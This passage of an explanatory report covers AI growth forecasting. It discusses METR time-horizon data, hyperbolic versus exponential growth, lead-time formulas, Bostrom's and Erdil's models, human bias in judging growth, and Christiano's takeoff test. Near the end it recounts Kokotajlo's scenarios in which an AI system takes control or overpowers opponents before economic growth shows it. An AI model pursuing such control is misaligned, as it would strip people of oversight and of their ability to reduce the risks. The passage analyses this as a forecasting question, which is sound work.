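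If AI accounts for 80% of the extra pace, AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which is less than a doubling. Across METR's interval, the factor ranges from 1.4 to 2.4. Cotra, who works at METR but describes the report as her colleagues' work, interpreted it as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. That is possible given these numbers, but far from settled.

There are several reasons to doubt even the 1.9 figure. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later speed-up. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. The result also depends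 on unreleased models, of which there are three according to Luisa Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, with the release of Claude Mythos, and no lasting change of pace.

Outsiders cannot easily settle these doubts, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details could help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much". In informal polls, employees put their own speed-up as high as twelvefold, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had earlier criticised a similar Anthropic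 survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

Even if Anthropic's pace of progress really doubled, that could be a one-time increase. AI assistants might make researchers twice as productive and then provide no further gains. Growth is hyperbolic only if each better generation of AI raises the pace again. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress within 12 months, but said it was not confident in that assessment.

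### Forecasts with shrinking doubling times

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the best-known forecast with shrinking doubling times in its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the group calling METR's series "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs."

One argument for such a curve is that if AI speeds up AI research, each doubling should arrive sooner than the last. Another is that a time horizon can become infinite without infinite ability, for example if a system reliably repairs its own mistakes. Moving from one-month tasks to two-month tasks might also require fewer new skills than moving from one hour to two. Fithian's results do not support this last point so far, because beyond 30 minutes every doubling of task length added about the same difficulty. But very few of the tasks were long enough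 to test it properly.

GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025, while the super-exponential curve in *AI 2027* showed four hours for the end of that year. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a discussion thread, called this strong evidence against the curve. In early 2026, however, METR's chart showed an 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, only months after the date on the curve.

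By November 2026 the forecast curve was further ahead of the data. According to Naam, the original forecast had AI systems completing tasks that take people months by then, but an estimate based on Anthropic's index put the figure at 30 to 40 hours. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, still said that month that an intelligence explosion seemed likely in 2027 after all.

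Naam's main criticism is that benchmark tasks are much tidier than real work. From the companies' own data, he calculates that AI's 80% horizon, the length of real research task it can complete 80% of the time, is only about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on the index are 41 and 33 times as long. A constant 33-fold gap would put real work only about five doublings behind those estimates, or 20 months if horizons double every four months. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than forecast between June and October, so the gap was widening.

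OpenAI's published success rates show how much this conclusion depends on the required reliability. A METR-style curve fitted to the two task lengths given above puts the 50% horizon at about 51 minutes in March and 133 minutes in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, which would mean a doubling time of about a year and a half. The fit is crude because it uses only two points per month, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. OpenAI also warned that staff may have changed which tasks they gave to the agents. If staff assigned harder tasks as the agents improved, the success rates understate the progress.

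### Testing for shrinking doubling times

If the doubling time starts at four months and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, growth is hyperbolic, with a growth exponent of about 1.15. The doublings take 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on, and the whole infinite series adds up to 40 months. The table compares this curve with one whose doubling time is constant and one whose growth rate rises at each doubling by an eighth of its starting value.

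| Doublings | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter | Growth rate rises by a fixed amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 months | 10.8 months | 10.8 months |
| 6 | 24 months | 18.7 months | 18.8 months |
| 10 | 40 months | 26.1 months | 27.1 months |
| 20 | 80 months | 35.1 months | 41.6 months |
| Infinity | never | month 40 | never |

When the hyperbola has doubled three times, it is only about five weeks ahead of the exponential. It has reached 8 times the starting level and the exponential 6.5 times, a gap of about 22%. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 extends from roughly half to 2.3 times the estimate, so no single measurement could reveal the difference. After six doublings, the hyperbola is about five months ahead and 2.5 times as high as the exponential. That is just outside the range for Opus 4.5 but well within the range for Opus 4.6, whose upper limit is 5.5 times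 the estimate.

Fitting a trend through many systems averages out some of the noise. With nearly three years of data, METR estimated the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161 days, or about 20% either way. On the hyperbola, the doubling time falls by 27% after three doublings and by 47% after six. A 27% fall within a year would be hard to distinguish from the error in the estimate. A 47% fall should be visible if METR can still measure the systems. Six doublings from a 12-hour horizon lead to tasks of 768 hours, or about 19 working weeks, and METR would need a reliable measurement of how long each task takes a human.

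The capability index is not limited by this shortage of long tasks, but it leaves the same ambiguity. Suppose the index rose 28 points in the two years to October 2026, an average of 14 a year, and that five points equal one doubling. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the index would have risen at about 11 points a year at the start and 19 at the end, and would have averaged 15.6 points a year over the last 14 months. OpenAI's figure since August 2025 is 16.4 points a year, which fits shrinking doubling times a little better than a steady 14. But the 14 and 16.4 figures come from different versions of the index, and that alone could explain the gap.

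Even if better data proved that doubling times were shrinking, they would not show whether a singularity lay ahead. The third curve in the table follows a version of the A log A law from *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. It reaches six doublings within two days of when the hyperbola does, and no existing measure of AI could distinguish them. Yet the hyperbola becomes infinite in month 40, when the third curve has doubled just under 19 times and remains finite.

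Any forecast of a singularity from a finite record therefore has to assume a formula for levels that nobody has observed. Ord points out that the conclusion depends heavily on this assumption. Someone who accepts only power laws will consider an exponent of exactly 1 vanishingly unlikely, so any sign of acceleration will seem to lead to a singularity. Allowing A log A as well makes it possible to accept the same acceleration without that conclusion. A record of exponential growth also cannot rule out a singularity, because growth could still speed up later.

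Genewein and colleagues call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption, because friction usually slows growth in real systems long before it reaches a singularity. They recommend measuring the sources of this friction and tracking indicators of how far AI has automated AI research. OpenAI wants governments to require companies to track and publish such indicators.

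## Calculating how much time a growth curve leaves

Given a growth law and a doubling time, we can calculate how long capability takes to rise from one level to another. For a society, the most useful interval is the lead time, from the level where people notice the growth to the level where it has large consequences.

### Lead time under exponential growth

Under exponential growth every doubling takes equally long, so the calculation only requires counting doublings:

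lead time = doubling time × log₂(level with large consequences / level at which people notice).

Suppose a government takes notice when AI systems do as much research as 10,000 people, and AI upends the world economy when it does as much as 10 million. The second level is 1,000 times the first, so the lead time is about ten doublings (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97). Writers on the intelligence explosion often have a rise of roughly this size in mind. Thorstad notes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel set their minimum for an intelligence explosion at 100 to 1,000 times the human level.

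| Doubling time | Tenfold rise (3.3 doublings) | Thousandfold rise (10 doublings) | Millionfold rise (20 doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 13 months | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 2 years | 6.6 years | 20 years | 40 years |
| 35 years (growth of 2% a year) | 116 years | almost 350 years | about 700 years |
| 1,000 years | 3,300 years | 10,000 years | 20,000 years |

The thousandfold figures for a two-year doubling time and for 2% annual growth come from Thorstad, who takes them to show that exponential growth is often too slow for an intelligence explosion. That is fair for his two cases, but whether exponential growth is fast enough depends on its doubling time. At a doubling time of four months, close to METR's recent estimates for the time horizon, a thousandfold rise takes little more than three years.

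### Why an exponential has no corner

Charts of exponential growth usually look flat for a long time and then bend sharply upwards. The position of the bend depends on where the chart ends, so it doesn't mark the moment when growth took off, although people often read it that way. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year. On a chart that ends in year 10, the vertical axis runs to 1,024, and the curve seems to bend around year 7, when it reaches an eighth of the chart's height. On a chart that ends in year 20, the axis runs to about a million, and the curve seems to bend around year 17. If the second chart is 20 centimetres tall, the curve in year 10 is a fifth of a millimetre above the bottom.

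The latest doubling always looks dramatic because it adds as much as the quantity had reached before it. If a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, it rises by 511 over the first nine years and by 512 in the tenth. Every doubling follows this pattern, so people at any point on the curve can look back on small gains and ahead to huge ones.

An exponential curve on a linear axis appears to turn sharply upward about three doublings before the end of the chart, wherever the chart ends. The steep part therefore lasts a year if the doubling time is four months, and 3,000 years if the doubling time is 1,000 years. The two charts look identical apart from the dates along the bottom. On a logarithmic axis, both curves are straight lines.

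### Time left under hyperbolic growth

A hyperbola does have a special date, its finite-time singularity, and there is a simple rule for how far away it is. When dA/dt = kA^p, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(p − 1), so each doubling takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the one before. If the next doubling takes D, all the remaining doublings form a geometric series that starts with D and adds up to

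time left = D/(1 − 2^(1 − p)).

| Growth exponent p | Time left, in lengths of the next doubling | If the next doubling takes 4 months | If it takes 35 years | If it takes 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 29.4 | 9.8 years | 1,030 years | 29,400 years |
| 1.2 | 7.7 | 2.6 years | 270 years | 7,700 years |
| 1.5 | 3.4 | 14 months | 120 years | 3,400 years |
| 2 | 2 | 8 months | 70 years | 2,000 years |

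D is the time the next doubling will take, which is shorter than the doubling time at the current pace because growth speeds up along the way. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, give an example with p = 1.39, using figures from Chan and colleagues as an illustration rather than a forecast. If A would double in 4.5 months at its current pace, the next doubling takes 3.9 months, and 16.7 months remain. If the next doubling itself takes 4.5 months, 19 months remain. Someone who knows only the current pace can instead calculate the time left by multiplying the doubling time at that pace by 1.44/(p − 1).

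Consider a quantity with p = 2 whose next doubling will take 1,000 years.

| Year | Level | Length of the next doubling | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,000 | 2 | 500 years | 1,000 years |
| 1,900 | 20 | 50 years | 100 years |
| 1,980 | 100 | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1,998 | 1,000 | 1 year | 2 years |

Hyperbolic growth can look slow for almost its whole course. In this example, every doubling takes more than 35 years for the first 1,930 years. A historian in year 1,900 would find no year on record in which the quantity grew by more than about 1%. Yet the growth is faster than exponential from the first day, and the formula reaches infinity within another century.

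Some other laws leave even more of the growth until the end. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* includes the equation dA/dt = e^A, which lags behind every hyperbola and catches up at the last instant. Suppose A starts at 1 and e^A is multiplied by a constant that puts the singularity 1,000 years away. A reaches about 8 with one year left and about 14 with one day left. A hyperbola with p = 2, the same starting level and the same singularity date would have reached about 365,000 by then.

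Large consequences need not wait for a singularity, so the lead time can be much shorter than the time left. For a hyperbola, the time needed to rise by a factor R is

lead time = time left × (1 − R^(1 − p)).

At p = 2, a thousandfold rise in A takes 99.9% of the time left before the singularity, so it hardly matters which of the two is used as the endpoint. At p = 1.05, the same rise takes only 29% of the time left. If the next doubling takes four months, the singularity is then almost ten years away, but A rises a thousandfold in 2.9 years, compared with 3.3 years under exponential growth. With an exponent this close to 1, the singularity date is a poor guide to when life would change. For laws that are not hyperbolic, Ord's integral of dA/f(A) gives the lead time if its upper limit is the level of A that would have large consequences, instead of infinity.

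### Bostrom's 18-month model

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives a well-known example of hyperbolic growth. As Thorstad reports it, the first doubling of intelligence takes 7.5 months, a thousandfold rise takes 17.9 months, and the formula reaches infinity at 18 months. These numbers do not fit a pure p = 2 curve, on which the first doubling would take half the total time, or nine months.

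Bostrom's own equation explains the difference. In his model, the speed of progress equals the design effort that goes into a system divided by the difficulty of improving it. He supposes that the difficulty falls in proportion as the system's intelligence, I, rises. At first people supply a constant effort c, which gives dI/dt = cI. This is exponential growth, and Bostrom sets its doubling time at 18 months, roughly in line with past progress in hardware and software. Later the system adds an effort equal to its own intelligence:

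dI/dt = (c + I)I.

The clock starts at what he calls the crossover, when the system contributes as much as the people do, so that I = c. Integrating from there gives the time in months for intelligence to grow by a factor x:

t = 18 × [1 − log₂(1 + 1/x)].

For x = 2 this gives 7.5 months, and for x = 1,000 it gives 17.97, which Bostrom rounded down to 17.9. The first doubling takes less than nine months because people still supply half of the effort at the start. The next three take 4.7, 2.7 and 1.5 months. As the human share shrinks toward zero, each doubling time approaches half the previous one, as on a pure p = 2 curve. Once intelligence has risen a thousandfold, less than a day remains before the curve becomes infinite.

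The 18 at the front of the formula is the doubling time before the crossover. If human designers had been doubling machine intelligence every 18 years, the same equation would reach infinity 18 years after the crossover. With a doubling time of 1,000 years, it would take 1,000 years. The feedback loop makes growth accelerate, but how soon the curve reaches infinity depends on the pace Bostrom assumed for human designers.

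The acceleration in turn depends on improvement getting easier as intelligence rises. Bostrom showed that if the difficulty stays constant and the system does all the work, growth is exponential. He also gave reasons why the difficulty might fall near the human level. For example, engineers who had just copied a human brain in software might soon find simpler versions that ran faster. Thorstad accepts that such early gains are plausible, but finds no argument that they would continue long enough to produce superintelligence. He points out that Bostrom expected diminishing returns to follow. This is a strong objection to using the model as a forecast, though Bostrom presented it only as an illustration and said that physical limits would end the growth if nothing else did first.

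### Erdil's eight-month estimate

Around 2022, the researcher Ege Erdil tried to replace the assumed pace with one taken from economic data. He measured the output of AI systems, x, as a fraction of world output. Once AI could do the work of people in improving AI, he supposed, x would follow

dx/dt = kx^1.5,

with an exponent close to the one Roodman had fitted to economic history.

To find k, Erdil compared spending on AI with the resulting growth in revenue. He took AI revenue to be $50 billion in 2021 and $60 billion in 2022, and investment in 2021 to be about $100 billion. World output was roughly $100 trillion, so investing 0.1% of world output had raised revenue by 0.01% of world output in a year. Dividing 0.0001 by 0.001^1.5 gives k = 3.2, which he rounded to 3.

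He then imagined that human-level AI arrived at once and that the world devoted its entire output to improving it, so that x = 1. The time to the singularity would be 1/(0.5 × 3) years, or eight months. World output would first double after about 70 days. The rule for hyperbolic growth gives the same result, since 3.4 times 70 days is also about eight months.

Erdil admitted that no one could usefully spend all of world output on AI, because prices would rise long before then. He thought 10% to 20% was the practical limit. With 10% of world output at the time, his formula gives about 25 months instead of eight. He also ran simulations with a range of inputs. When human-level AI arrived late, in a much richer world, the middle half of the results spanned one month to one year. When it arrived earlier, they spanned about four months to three years, because a smaller economy had less to spend.

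The revenue and investment figures are the most out of date. The revenue in Erdil's estimate grew by a fifth in a year, while Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies had grown several-fold a year since 2024. Newer figures would not necessarily shorten the estimate. If both the investment and the yearly gain in revenue were ten times as large, k would fall to 1 and the estimate would lengthen to two years, because under the formula ten times the investment should produce about 32 times the gain. Erdil also treated AI research as work done almost entirely by people, but AI systems now do part of it.

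The exponent has not become outdated in the same way, but it was always a guess because it came from the growth of human economies. Revenue is also an uncertain measure of capability, since it can rise when sellers find more customers for the same system. The estimate is most useful as an example of how to calculate a waiting time from data.

### Which errors matter most

If growth is exponential, a tenfold error in estimating the level at which AI has large consequences moves the date by 3.3 doublings. That is 13 months at a doubling time of four months, but 3,300 years at a doubling time of 1,000 years. On the 2,000-year hyperbola, the quantity reaches 1,000 in year 1,998 and 10,000 less than two years later, so two people who disagree tenfold about what level is dangerous would still give nearly the same date.

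An error in the doubling time changes the lead time by the same proportion. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, and at those rates a thousandfold rise takes between 2.9 and 4.4 years.

A mistake about the growth exponent p can cause a much larger error. If the next doubling takes 35 years, a thousandfold rise takes about 700 years at p = 0.8, 350 years at p = 1, 116 years at p = 1.5 and 70 years at p = 2. A wrong exponent can therefore change the estimate from centuries to decades, but not to months, because the next doubling alone takes 35 years in every case.

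Small errors in the exponent build up over long periods. Erdil considered a world economy growing at 0.1% a year in the year 1. With p = 2 it would have reached infinity around the year 1000, and with p = 1.5 around the year 2000. Because no singularity has occurred, he thought it hard to argue for an exponent above 2. Raising p from 1.5 to 1.55 moves the date to about 1819, almost two centuries earlier.

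The uncertainty is greatest near p = 1, where a small difference in p determines whether there is a singularity at all. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that r, the returns to research, is between 0.73 and 2.09 with 90% probability. With a current doubling time of 4.5 months and the difficulty parameter β from their example, r = 2.09 leaves about six months before the singularity, r = 1.05 leaves almost 11 years, and an r of 1 or less produces no singularity.

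They put a probability distribution over this range, which gives a 74% chance that the loop accelerates. If it does, the median time left is 17 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. The average is infinite because values of r just above 1 give arbitrarily long waits, so a forecaster this unsure of the exponent should report a median and a range instead. The results also depend on the range used, which Li and colleagues do not claim to have confirmed. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* draws a similar lesson for companies and regulators, since all existing measurements of intelligence are too rough to distinguish cases close to the border.

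Chance would make the date uncertain even if everyone knew the exponent. Li and colleagues also model progress as a series of breakthroughs that arrive at random, at a rate that rises with capability. Suppose each breakthrough doubles capability and the first takes 4.5 months on average. The average time to the singularity is then 19 months, but 90% of runs fall between about 10 and 32 months. The standard deviation stays at about 37% of the expected time left, so waiting does not reduce the relative uncertainty of the forecast.

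In the same model, a government might need 12 months to put a safeguard in place and want a 95% chance of finishing before the singularity. Because the time left varies so much, it would have to start while the next doubling is still expected to take at least 5.6 months. At 5.6 months, the expected time left is almost two years. If the government started when the expected time left was 12 months, it would finish too late in more than half of cases, because a few very long waits pull the average above the median.

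### Where the formulas stop applying

All these formulas assume that the same growth law holds from one level to the other. As Thorstad stresses, fast growth has to last. If it stopped after five doublings, for example, the total rise would be 32-fold instead of a thousandfold.

A ceiling on capability lengthens the lead time, but often by less than one might expect. Suppose capability follows the equation for growth towards a ceiling from the section on growth laws, and the ceiling is twice the level at which the consequences become large. A thousandfold rise to that level then takes about 11 of the original doubling times instead of 10. If the ceiling is only 1% above that level, the rise takes between 16 and 17. At a doubling time of four months, the lead time grows from 3.3 years to 3.7 in the first case and 5.5 in the second. If the ceiling is below that level, the large consequences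 never occur.

The hyperbolic rule also fails once it calls for doublings faster than any research cycle allows. If no doubling in the 2,000-year example can take less than a year, the curve is unchanged until year 1,998, when the quantity has risen a thousandfold. From then on it doubles once a year, so the next thousandfold rise takes ten years instead of less than two. This limit removes the singularity but doesn't delay the first thousandfold rise.

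Li and colleagues study an equation in which a fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it in research has the same effect as a floor. With a three-month delay and their central estimate of r, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so each doubling of capability still takes less time than the last.

Ord adds that a hyperbola will probably stop fitting earlier than an exponential, but not necessarily at a lower level. For example, if both curves take a year to double for the first time and the limit is a thousand times the starting level, a hyperbola with p = 2 reaches the limit in just under two years and an exponential in about ten, provided each formula holds until then.

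## Judging when people would notice the growth

The lead time starts when people notice the growth, so noticing it one doubling late shortens the lead time by one doubling time. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how well people judge growth, and most people do badly even when they can see all the numbers.

### Experiments on exponential growth bias

In the classic experiment, which Wagenaar and Sagaria published in 1975, people saw five yearly values of an index and estimated its value five years later. One series was 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, with each number about 2.7 times the last. The correct answer is 22,026, but 90% of the participants gave less than half of that.

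*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) describes these errors with a formula. If a quantity grows by a factor of e^b each year, people extrapolate as if it grew by a factor of αe^(βb), where α is usually close to 1. For most people, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. With α = 1, someone who sees the series above as numbers expects growth of 22% a year instead of 172% and arrives at about 400, while someone who sees it as a graph expects 4% a year and arrives at about 180.

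A β of 0.20 means judging growth as if its doubling time were five times as long as it is. If people judged AI in the same way, they would take a four-month doubling time to be 20 months, and expect a thousandfold rise to take about 17 years instead of 3.3. For a quantity that grows 2% a year, they would expect 4% growth over a decade instead of 22%, and would have plenty of time to correct the mistake. With a doubling time of 1,000 years, the quantity grows by only 0.7% in a decade, so the mistake hardly matters.

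*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) found that showing people a longer record does not help. People do better when the series is inverted so that it falls. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 Dutch students 21 falling series, with 30 seconds for each. Among those who predicted a later value, the median β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter extrapolated correctly. Others estimated when the series would reach a given level, and even those at the edge of the worst quarter were at most two years late on a five-year forecast. In a second experiment, 27 students judged which of two partly drawn curves would reach the edge of the graph first. The curves always reached it together, but 67% of the answers favoured the one whose steep part was already visible. People might therefore judge AI progress better from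 a falling measure, such as the price of a fixed capability, than from a rising one.

Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, found the same bias in decisions about money. They used US household surveys from 1977 and 1983, according to Levy and Tasoff (2015), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*. The surveys asked people how much they would expect to repay in total on a $1,000 purchase over 12 monthly instalments, and what interest rate that implied. If someone answers $1,200 and 20%, the true rate is about 35% a year, because the borrower repays the loan monthly and owes only about half of it on average. Households with a stronger bias borrowed more and saved less than otherwise similar households, but this comparison cannot prove that the bias was the cause.

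Borrowers don't have to overcome the bias if someone else does the calculation. In a separate study of households with several loans, Stango and Zinman compared lenders that faced stricter and looser enforcement of disclosure rules. Their results suggest that lenders cannot exploit the bias when they must state the interest rate. For AI, the equivalent would be a published doubling time. People seldom look for such help themselves, perhaps because they think they don't need it. *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence* (Levy and Tasoff, 2017) reports a laboratory experiment in which people overestimated their ability to answer questions about exponential growth, with or without a spreadsheet.

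Instruction helped during the coronavirus pandemic. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of American participants, run in March 2020, when US cases were doubling every three days. In the first, people guessed the number of US cases on each of five recent days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth over that period, by 45.7% on average. People can therefore have a fair idea of the current level and still miss how fast it is rising.

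In the second study, some participants first read three sentences explaining that many people wrongly assume that cases rise at a steady pace and that cases kept doubling every three days. This reduced the error but did not eliminate it. In the third, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days later. With cases doubling every three days, the number should rise 32-fold. Participants who first estimated the number at four intermediate dates gave final estimates 173% higher than those who estimated only the final number.

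In both studies, the participants who got help also supported social distancing more, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker than for the change in their estimates. Lammers and colleagues note that earlier attempts to correct the bias had mostly failed, and suggest that people were more receptive this time because the virus threatened them personally. The same instruction might do less to correct estimates of AI growth, because most people do not experience AI as an immediate threat.

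The closest experiments on AI are in Nathan Meikle and Bryan Bonner's *Unaware and Unaccepting* (2024). They recruited several hundred people in the United States, according to the University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*. Participants tended to underestimate AI because of exponential growth bias, and they rejected unwelcome conclusions even when these followed from their own predicted growth rates. But the questions were about AI decades from now, so nobody can check the answers yet.

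The University of Kansas article also contains an accidental example of the bias. It quotes Meikle as saying that a penny doubled 64 times comes to more than $184 billion. The true figure is about $184 quadrillion, a million times as much.

### Getting used to slow change

When growth is slow, people may get used to each new level before the next one arrives. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) measured how quickly people get used to changes in temperature. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, counted the posts about weather in each county each week, and compared the county's temperatures with those for the same week in 1981–1990.

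People posted more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and season. But once a county had been unusually cold for more than five years in a row, people there no longer remarked on it. They judged what was normal by the weather of two to eight years earlier, and mostly by the more recent years in that period. Their posts on other subjects were still gloomier in such weather even after five to ten years, so they had not become more comfortable with it.

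Moore and colleagues applied this moving standard to climate projections with high emissions. In these projections, the United States warms a great deal over the century compared with the 1981–2010 average, but the typical year is only slightly warmer than what people would remember as normal, and 26% of years are cooler.

A similar calculation shows which growth curves people would notice. Suppose they compare today with five years ago and notice once the difference reaches 25%. Exponential growth produces the same percentage change every five years, so people notice only if the quantity doubles in about 15 and a half years or less. At 2% a year, it grows about 10% in five years, and nobody ever notices, even though it grows a thousandfold in 350 years. If it doubles every four months, it grows about 33,000-fold in five years, and people notice almost immediately.

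Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage change over five years keeps rising, so people eventually notice. With p = 2, the level is inversely proportional to the time left before the singularity, so it rises by 25% as the time left falls from 25 years to 20. People therefore notice when 20 years remain, whether the whole curve takes a century or 10,000 years. On the 2,000-year hyperbola from the previous section, they would notice in year 1,980, 18 years before the quantity reached 1,000. With p = 1.2, people on a long curve would notice about 110 years before the singularity.

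The five-year memory comes from a study of weather in one country, so it may not apply to AI. Weather varies, so people can easily attribute a warm year to chance, but they can't as easily do that with a program that writes working software for the first time. Moore and colleagues also thought people might get used to storms, floods and wildfires more slowly than to average temperatures. Their result is therefore a better guide to how people notice gradual improvements in something they use every day, such as machine translation, than to how they notice a new ability or a serious accident.

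### A small part of a large total

Even people with long memories may miss fast growth if they watch a total in which the growing part is still small. Suppose human output stays at 100, while AI output starts at 1 and triples every year.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth of the total that year | AI share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 | – | 1% |
| 1 | 3 | 103 | 2% | 3% |
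| 2 | 9 | 109 | 6% | 8% |
| 3 | 27 | 127 | 17% | 21% |
| 4 | 81 | 181 | 43% | 45% |
| 5 | 243 | 343 | 90% | 71% |

Total output seems to accelerate although each part grows at a constant rate, as with the combined revenue of the AI companies. The total can never grow faster than AI output, which grows 200% a year, but an economist who saw only the total might fit a hyperbola to it and predict a singularity.

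If AI output tripled every century, the table would look the same with centuries in place of years. Growth of 90% in the fifth century would average only 0.64% a year, slower than world output grows today.

The faster AI output grows, the less warning economists get from total output before AI overtakes human output. Suppose they notice when AI adds two percentage points to annual growth in total output. If AI output triples each year, they notice when it is 1% of human output, a little over four years before it overtakes human output. If it grows tenfold each year, they notice at about 0.2%, but have only 2.7 years left. If it grows 10% a year, they don't notice until it reaches 25%, and they then have 14.5 years.

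Hyperbolic growth in a small sector is even harder to see. Suppose 99% of the economy grows at 2% a year, while the other 1% follows a hyperbola with p = 2 that reaches infinity in year 20.

| Year | Annual growth rate of the small sector | Annual growth rate of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 10% | 2.1% |
| 15 | 20% | 2.5% |
| 18 | 50% | 5.2% |
| 19 | 100% | 14% |

Someone who waits for the total to grow at 3% a year notices the growth with 3.6 years left, but tracking the small sector would show by year 10 that its growth rate has doubled.

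Growth in the whole economy would give less warning if the hyperbola were slower. If the small sector reached infinity in year 200, the rest of the economy would have grown more than fiftyfold by then, and total growth would not reach 3% a year until 1.9 years before the end. The sector's own growth rate would still reach 10% ten years before the end. But for the first 150 years the sector would grow more slowly than the rest of the economy, so economists would have little reason to watch it.

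### Christiano's test for a slow takeoff

In 2018, Christiano proposed a test based on world output. A takeoff counts as slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before the first two-year doubling, and so on.

Doubling in four years means growing 19% a year, several times as fast as the world economy grows now. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) gives Bostrom's older definitions, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A takeoff that is slow by Christiano's test could therefore be moderate by Bostrom's, and most people would probably find it sudden.

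AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without having doubled before in a period four times as long, and found two. Output doubled in the thousand years between 4000 and 3000 BCE, but had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also doubled in the 6,000 years up to 4000 BCE, around the beginning of farming, and probably had not doubled in any earlier period of 24,000 years. The industrial revolution was not one of these times, so it was slow by this standard.

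Both exceptions could come from the large errors in early output estimates. They also show that the general form of the test compares the length of one doubling with the next but sets no limit on how long either takes. A takeoff can therefore count as "fast" even if output takes thousands of years to double, as it did for the first farmers.

A critic of Christiano's test objected that gradual progress in AI could still fail it, because AI might have little effect on world output until shortly before it transformed the economy. Christiano replied by calculating where the boundary between slow and fast takeoff lies if AI output simply adds to human output. If AI output triples every year, the total first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output. In the four years before that, AI output rises from about 1% to 100% of human output, which nearly doubles the total.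 Ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference, so the takeoff barely counts as slow. If AI output quadruples every year, it adds only about 50% to the total in the four years before the first one-year doubling, so the takeoff counts as fast.

Christiano thought AI output was already growing more than threefold a year, which by itself would point to a fast takeoff. But he also expected people and AI to be complements, producing more together than the sum of what each would produce alone. Suppose people use AI so well that each tripling of AI raises world output by 25%. World output then doubles in just over three years, well before any one-year doubling. The critic thought this effect would be too weak to matter.

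When Christiano proposed the test, he put the chance of a fast takeoff at 30%. He later raised it to between 40% and 50%, but almost all of that was for cases close to the boundary, where people would live through much the same few years whether or not the takeoff counted as fast.

### Decisive events before output grows

Kokotajlo objected to any use of world output to judge a takeoff. He cared most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. More capable AI would cause both this loss and faster economic growth, but the two might require different capabilities and take different lengths of time to follow. He argued that the point of no return would probably come first.

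Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but world output still seemed to be following its old trend. Growth did not pick up strongly until around 1850. He conceded that the analogy is far from perfect. Those conquests also took two centuries, so people had many other chances to notice them.

He also described two scenarios in which Christiano's test would mislead. In one, companies take years to put new AI to use, so a more advanced system takes control before output speeds up. The takeoff counts as fast, although people have had years of warning from weaker but profitable AI products. In the other, a government builds a human-level system that costs $10,000 per hour of thought, too expensive to change the economy quickly but clever enough to overcome its opponents. World output later doubles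 in four years before it doubles in one, so the takeoff counts as slow, although the decisive moment has already passed.

Christiano still expected output to accelerate first. He argued that AI products have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies could put them to use in the months or years before much better versions arrived. The history of steam engines, electric motors and computers gives some support to Kokotajlo, because businesses had to reorganise around each one and output could even fall at first. But this history is evidence only about the delay in output, not about whether AI could take control in the meantime.

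The delay before AI affects world output matters far more when AI improves quickly. If the delay is five years and capability doubles every four months, capability will have doubled 15 times before the first improvement shows up in output statistics. If capability doubles every 35 years, it will have risen by only about 10% in that time.

### Observers inside and outside the speed-up

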